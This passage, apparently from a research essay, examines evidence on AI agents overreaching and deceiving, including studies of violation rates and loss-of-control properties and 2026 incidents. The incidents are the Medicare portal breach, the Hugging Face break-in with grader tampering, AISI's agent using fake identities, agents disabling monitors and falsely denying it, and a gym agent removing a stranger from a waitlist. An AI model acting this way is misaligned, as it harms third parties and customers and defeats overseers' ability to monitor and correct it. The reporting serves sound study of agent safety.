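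Newer models didn't consistently break the rules more or less often than older ones. Li and colleagues ran their target-driven scenarios on nine pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same product family. The newer model had a higher violation rate in four pairs and a lower one in five. Only two of the changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0 to 62.8 per cent for Grok and from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent for GPT. Size didn't have a consistent effect either. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model broke the rules more often than the smaller one, while the larger of two Qwen models broke them less often.

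These comparisons suggest that success and overreach are strongly associated when agents that can barely do a job are compared with agents that can, but weakly or not at all among the best agents. Customers mostly choose among capable agents, so their preference for agents that finish the work may do little to spread overreach as long as the job can be done within the rules. The comparisons don't cover jobs that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule, where success and overreach are practically the same thing, as the blocked jobs showed.

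### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues rated 19 earlier studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and situational awareness. Three members of the team independently scored each study's validity. The team calls the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

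Strategic deception had the broadest support, with six of seven assessments finding evidence for it. But most of those studies gave the model strong hints or explicit instructions, so they provide little evidence about unprompted deception. No study received the top rating for resemblance to real use. Uuk and colleagues also preferred influential studies, which may have biased their selection towards striking results.

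Two earlier studies of self-preservation relied on artificial crises that made the model's goals very prominent. Hopman and colleagues and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues later used more ordinary settings and found much lower rates. The studies measured different behaviours, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the newer results make it more likely that the artificial crises produced part of the earlier behaviour.

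The evidence was, on balance, against situational awareness. Three of the six studies had negative results, including the one with the best methods, in which the models failed most of the awareness tests. The positive studies could not rule out that the models had memorised facts about themselves or about well-known tests. The rating of "weakly implausible" was the least certain of the ratings, because more generous scoring would have changed it to "weakly plausible".

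These ratings cover systems available up to mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Earlier awareness would also have been easy to miss if it appeared only in a model's actions. The 19 studies came out before Schoen and Nitishinskaya's work on metagaming in an OpenAI model.

In the newer tests, finished agents rarely showed open signs of recognising that they were being tested. Hopman and colleagues found that models mentioned the possibility of a test in at most 2 per cent of baseline runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs (0.65 per cent). The agent avoided the shortcut in ten of those cases, but agents avoided it in about 95 per cent of all runs, so these few cases cannot show that recognising a test made them behave better.

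Both counts depend on what the models wrote. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and some developers do not reveal a model's full reasoning. The counts could be low because the tests looked like real work, or because the models did not write down their suspicions. To find out which, researchers would have to vary how much a job looks like a test while keeping the job itself the same, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

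## Incidents with deployed agents and how buyers responded

Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 began as tests, but the agents acted on real companies and people. These cases show what agents can do outside a simulation, but not what customers' agents usually do. The table lists three of them, along with one case from an AI company's internal work and one from a consumer's daily life.

| Case | Setting | Main capability at work | Step beyond the task | Deception |
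|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Developer's test | Persistence | Reached non-public files after a refusal | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Developer's test | Persistence and resource acquisition | Broke into another company's systems to look for answers | Attempts to mislead automatic graders |
| Public software project, July 2026 | Government test | Persistence | Tried to get malicious code accepted | Fake identities |
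| Gym waiting list, August 2026 | Consumer use | Autonomous goal pursuit | Removed a stranger from the list | None, since the agent told its user |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Developer's internal work | Autonomous goal pursuit | Silenced security alerts and removed a monitor | One false denial |

### Tests that reached real systems

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines in the online statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from some information, and the agent bypassed the block and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said these included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

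Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was taking part in an internal evaluation, but any customer might set the same task. Customers want an agent to keep trying when a link is broken or a server is busy, and this agent treated a limit on its access as the same kind of obstacle.

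The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, happened during a much less ordinary task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to a test of hacking skill. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, mainly on a research model it did not intend to release.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had created without authorisation. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they could reason, the more likely they were to join the board. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

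A customer might want an agent that works on a hard problem for days, but this persistence gained the agents nothing. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued the attack because they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not. This reasoning about the grading was a form of metagaming.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might help the group. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although the group had formed to pass a test. Other agents saw the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. One agent hesitated to attack another company's systems, then went ahead after a second agent told it to.

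The agents also tried to trick the automatic graders by tampering with records of their own work. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. These attempts still count as strategic deception as Uuk and colleagues use the term, because it includes deceiving a model.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the system prompt and software from its products, the agents broke into infrastructure less often, by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons, so the agents customers buy are considerably safer than the ones in this test. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Some training tasks were impossible by accident, such as one that depended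 on online files the agent could not open. A developer that rewards finished work can also reward cheating by mistake when it trains a commercial agent.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also examined the breach, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms of their review and limited it to about the week of the incident.

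The clearest deception occurred later in July, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

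Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, much like the false emergency in the flood case. A mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, but other agents misbehaved even with the information they needed. AISI had also given the agents open internet access without telling them what they must not do there. AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, so the agent may have thought for some of the time that it was deceiving characters in an exercise.

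### Agents in everyday work

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent had earlier been told not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and decided that this also covered automatic security alerts. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied removing it.

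Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they knew that the monitoring existed. If they disabled it to avoid oversight, they were seeking power, because disabling it gave them more freedom from correction. They may instead have followed routine instructions too literally. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as the cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial could also have been a lie or a mistake. A customer would want an agent to copy code faithfully, but not to decide for itself that the safety monitor was unnecessary.

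In the gym case, an Australian consumer named Andrew used an agent called OpenClaw to book fitness classes, and it found a way to book them weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. Schneier recounts in *AI Genie in the Wild* that the agent replied that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, the agent could not undo the removal.

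Andrew wanted to move up the list, but he had asked a question and had not told the agent to remove anyone. The agent openly went beyond what he asked and harmed a stranger who had never used it.

In other cases, the agent harmed the customer using it. TechRound reports that a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. When people arrived to collect cars, rental staff could not find their bookings. Mint describes a milder case from September 2026, in which Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's pickup address. The reviewer had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said the agent had stayed within its privacy controls. On that view, the agent was authorised, and the fault was that the customer misunderstood the permission.

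The gym agent and the PocketOS agent both told their users what they had done. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit also admitted that it had deleted a customer's database without permission. These cases do not show that customers' agents rarely deceive them, because a missing database is hard to overlook, but customers cannot report a lie they have not detected. Researchers who run a test can also search complete records of what the agents did, as OpenAI and AISI did, but most customers never look at such records.

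### Three collections of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents clearly and knowingly acted against their users' intentions. By May 2026 it contained 44 cases, of which 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 occurred during real use. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence.

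Overreach and deception occur together in 25 of the 44 cases (57 per cent), but this share is not an estimate of how often overreaching agents deceive people, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only those it considered most interesting. Anthropic's published reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24 public cases and OpenAI supplied 3, but this difference may only reflect that Anthropic described its cases in more detail.

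OpenAI began its own public list in September 2026 with six cases, mostly from development and testing. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that in one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users. In another, a model found a key online and used it without permission, then made up the figures it needed when it couldn't find them. By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

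*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with 695 incidents from two public databases of news reports about AI. The paper is a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents. Its collection covers far more than the agents in this section, including a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023. Wang and colleagues copied the databases on 17 June 2026, the day before the Medicare breach.

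Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure and found that every type occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked alone. More autonomous agents caused some harm that was harder to contain, including harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. In 2025, for example, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's ability to notice, stop or reverse an agent's actions depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. A customer can therefore limit the damage by granting fewer permissions, without changing supplier.

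### Why these counts are not rates

None of the collections records how many jobs agents did without incident. The number of published cases also depends on whether anyone notices a case and then makes it public:

published cases = jobs × rate of overreach × share noticed × share published.

Suppose agents do a million jobs and overreach in one of every thousand. If people notice 5 per cent of those cases and publish a tenth of what they notice, the public learns of five. If the company then searches its records, finds half the cases and still publishes a tenth, the public count rises to 50, although the agents have not changed. OpenAI searched its records after the Hugging Face breach, which may explain why so many of its cases date from the previous two months.

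The share of incidents that companies publish can also change. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but did not disclose it. It later said the episode was not a security incident, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. After criticism for not disclosing it, the company created rules for publishing such cases. It also warned that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

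To check how much their search had missed, Wang and colleagues read 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents from the two databases alone. The databases also overlap little. Of the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 were in one database and 16 in the other, but only six were in both.

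In AISI's test, where the number of attempts is known, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. This rate comes from a single exercise with some safety filters switched off. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

### Thickstun and Schneier on "rogue AI"

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned in an interview with the news agency Anadolu against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He thinks the agents pursued the objectives people gave them, but in ways those people did not intend. He said the science-fiction scenario, in which AI rapidly improves until nobody can control it, "does not seem" to have happened. He also suspects a sales pitch, arguing that AI companies gain from making their systems sound powerful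 and that OpenAI could benefit from regulation that gives large AI companies a central role.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, thinks the incidents have become hard to dismiss as publicity because similar behaviour has appeared in tests by other organisations. But he does not believe the agents are malicious. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person did not want, and calls the gym booking "a perfect example".

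The two men largely agree about the mechanism but differ over how seriously to take the pattern. The evidence favours Schneier on publicity. AISI has no model to sell, and its report describes its own mistakes. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach nearly three months afterwards by writing to a public mailbox, which is an unlikely way to seek publicity.

Thickstun's caution about the word "rogue" also fits most of the incidents, since the agents were still working on an assigned task. The Hugging Face agents that abandoned their tasks to collect access for the group are harder to fit into either man's description. For customers, though, the genie is the more relevant danger, because an agent with no goal of its own can still carry out a request in the wrong way.

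### Whether buyers cut back

In the earlier sales model, overreach declines only if buyers penalise it strongly enough. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, and 65 per cent said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, according to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*. Of those, 29.2 per cent, or about 19 per cent of all respondents, reported a measurable effect on the business, such as exposed data or lost money.

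Cequence, a security company, benefits when customers worry about agents. The answers also depended on what each person counted as out of scope, which might include a harmless extra step. The 65 per cent figure is reasonable evidence that companies using agents are familiar with overreach, but poor evidence of how often it does damage.

The answers about permissions may be more useful, since they concern what companies do. Almost half of the organisations (48.5 per cent) were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 per cent gave agents the minimum access for their tasks. At least 15 per cent were therefore very confident without limiting access in this way. About a third (34.2 per cent) checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, and most of the others relied on periodic reviews or standing permissions.

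If these answers are typical, most buyers had not adopted the strictest limits by summer 2026. But a single survey can't show whether companies cut permissions after an incident, because it doesn't compare the same companies before and after.

Buyers also have less reason to act when someone else suffers, which is the externality that Catalini and colleagues describe. Neither the stranger on the gym's waiting list nor the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to manipulate had a contract with the agent's maker to cancel. Even a victim with some influence may respond mildly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

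### Limits from developers and governments

Developers did more than buyers visibly did. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also expanded its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders address the pressure that impossible tasks create, much as the option to report an obstacle did in *Instrumental Choices*.

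Some of the new limits affect customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The check runs while the agent works and does not approve each step first, so it may catch a harmful action only after it has happened. OpenAI still advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the model had also overcome earlier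 problems with "laziness".

In this case, a trait that customers want got better while overreach and deception got worse, which is the combination that correlated selection requires. However, this is only one model, and the changes may have had separate causes. The developer also cancelled the product rather than sell it, so its overreach has zero weight in the sales-weighted market average.

It is less clear that customers caused the decision. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI may have been responding to governments, its own safety standards or the customers it expected to lose.

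After the gym booking, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated its advice that agents may find loopholes in the tasks people give them. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law was adequate. It also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected system. These steps may reduce future harm, but advice and inquiries do not themselves restrict what developers can sell, as Florida's request would if the court granted it.

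### Whether incidents cost developers sales

These cases do not show that an incident has cost a developer sales. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra presumably cost OpenAI some revenue, at least temporarily, and Anthropic released a competing model the same day. But OpenAI gave up that revenue to avoid selling a faulty product, which is different from losing customers because of one.

To see how buyers responded to incidents, a researcher could compare renewals among customers whose agents had overreached with renewals among similar customers who had no such trouble. This would be a better test than a company's total revenue, which can grow for other reasons. Contracts could also show whether buyers had begun to demand guarantees, and insurance policies could show whether insurers had raised prices or excluded damage by agents, but incident reports contain none of this information.

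Customers who want to leave a vendor also need a better alternative. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that by late August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all gone beyond their intended limits in tests. A buyer that reads about one company's incident may find a similar one at its competitors, and may sensibly restrict its current agent instead of switching.
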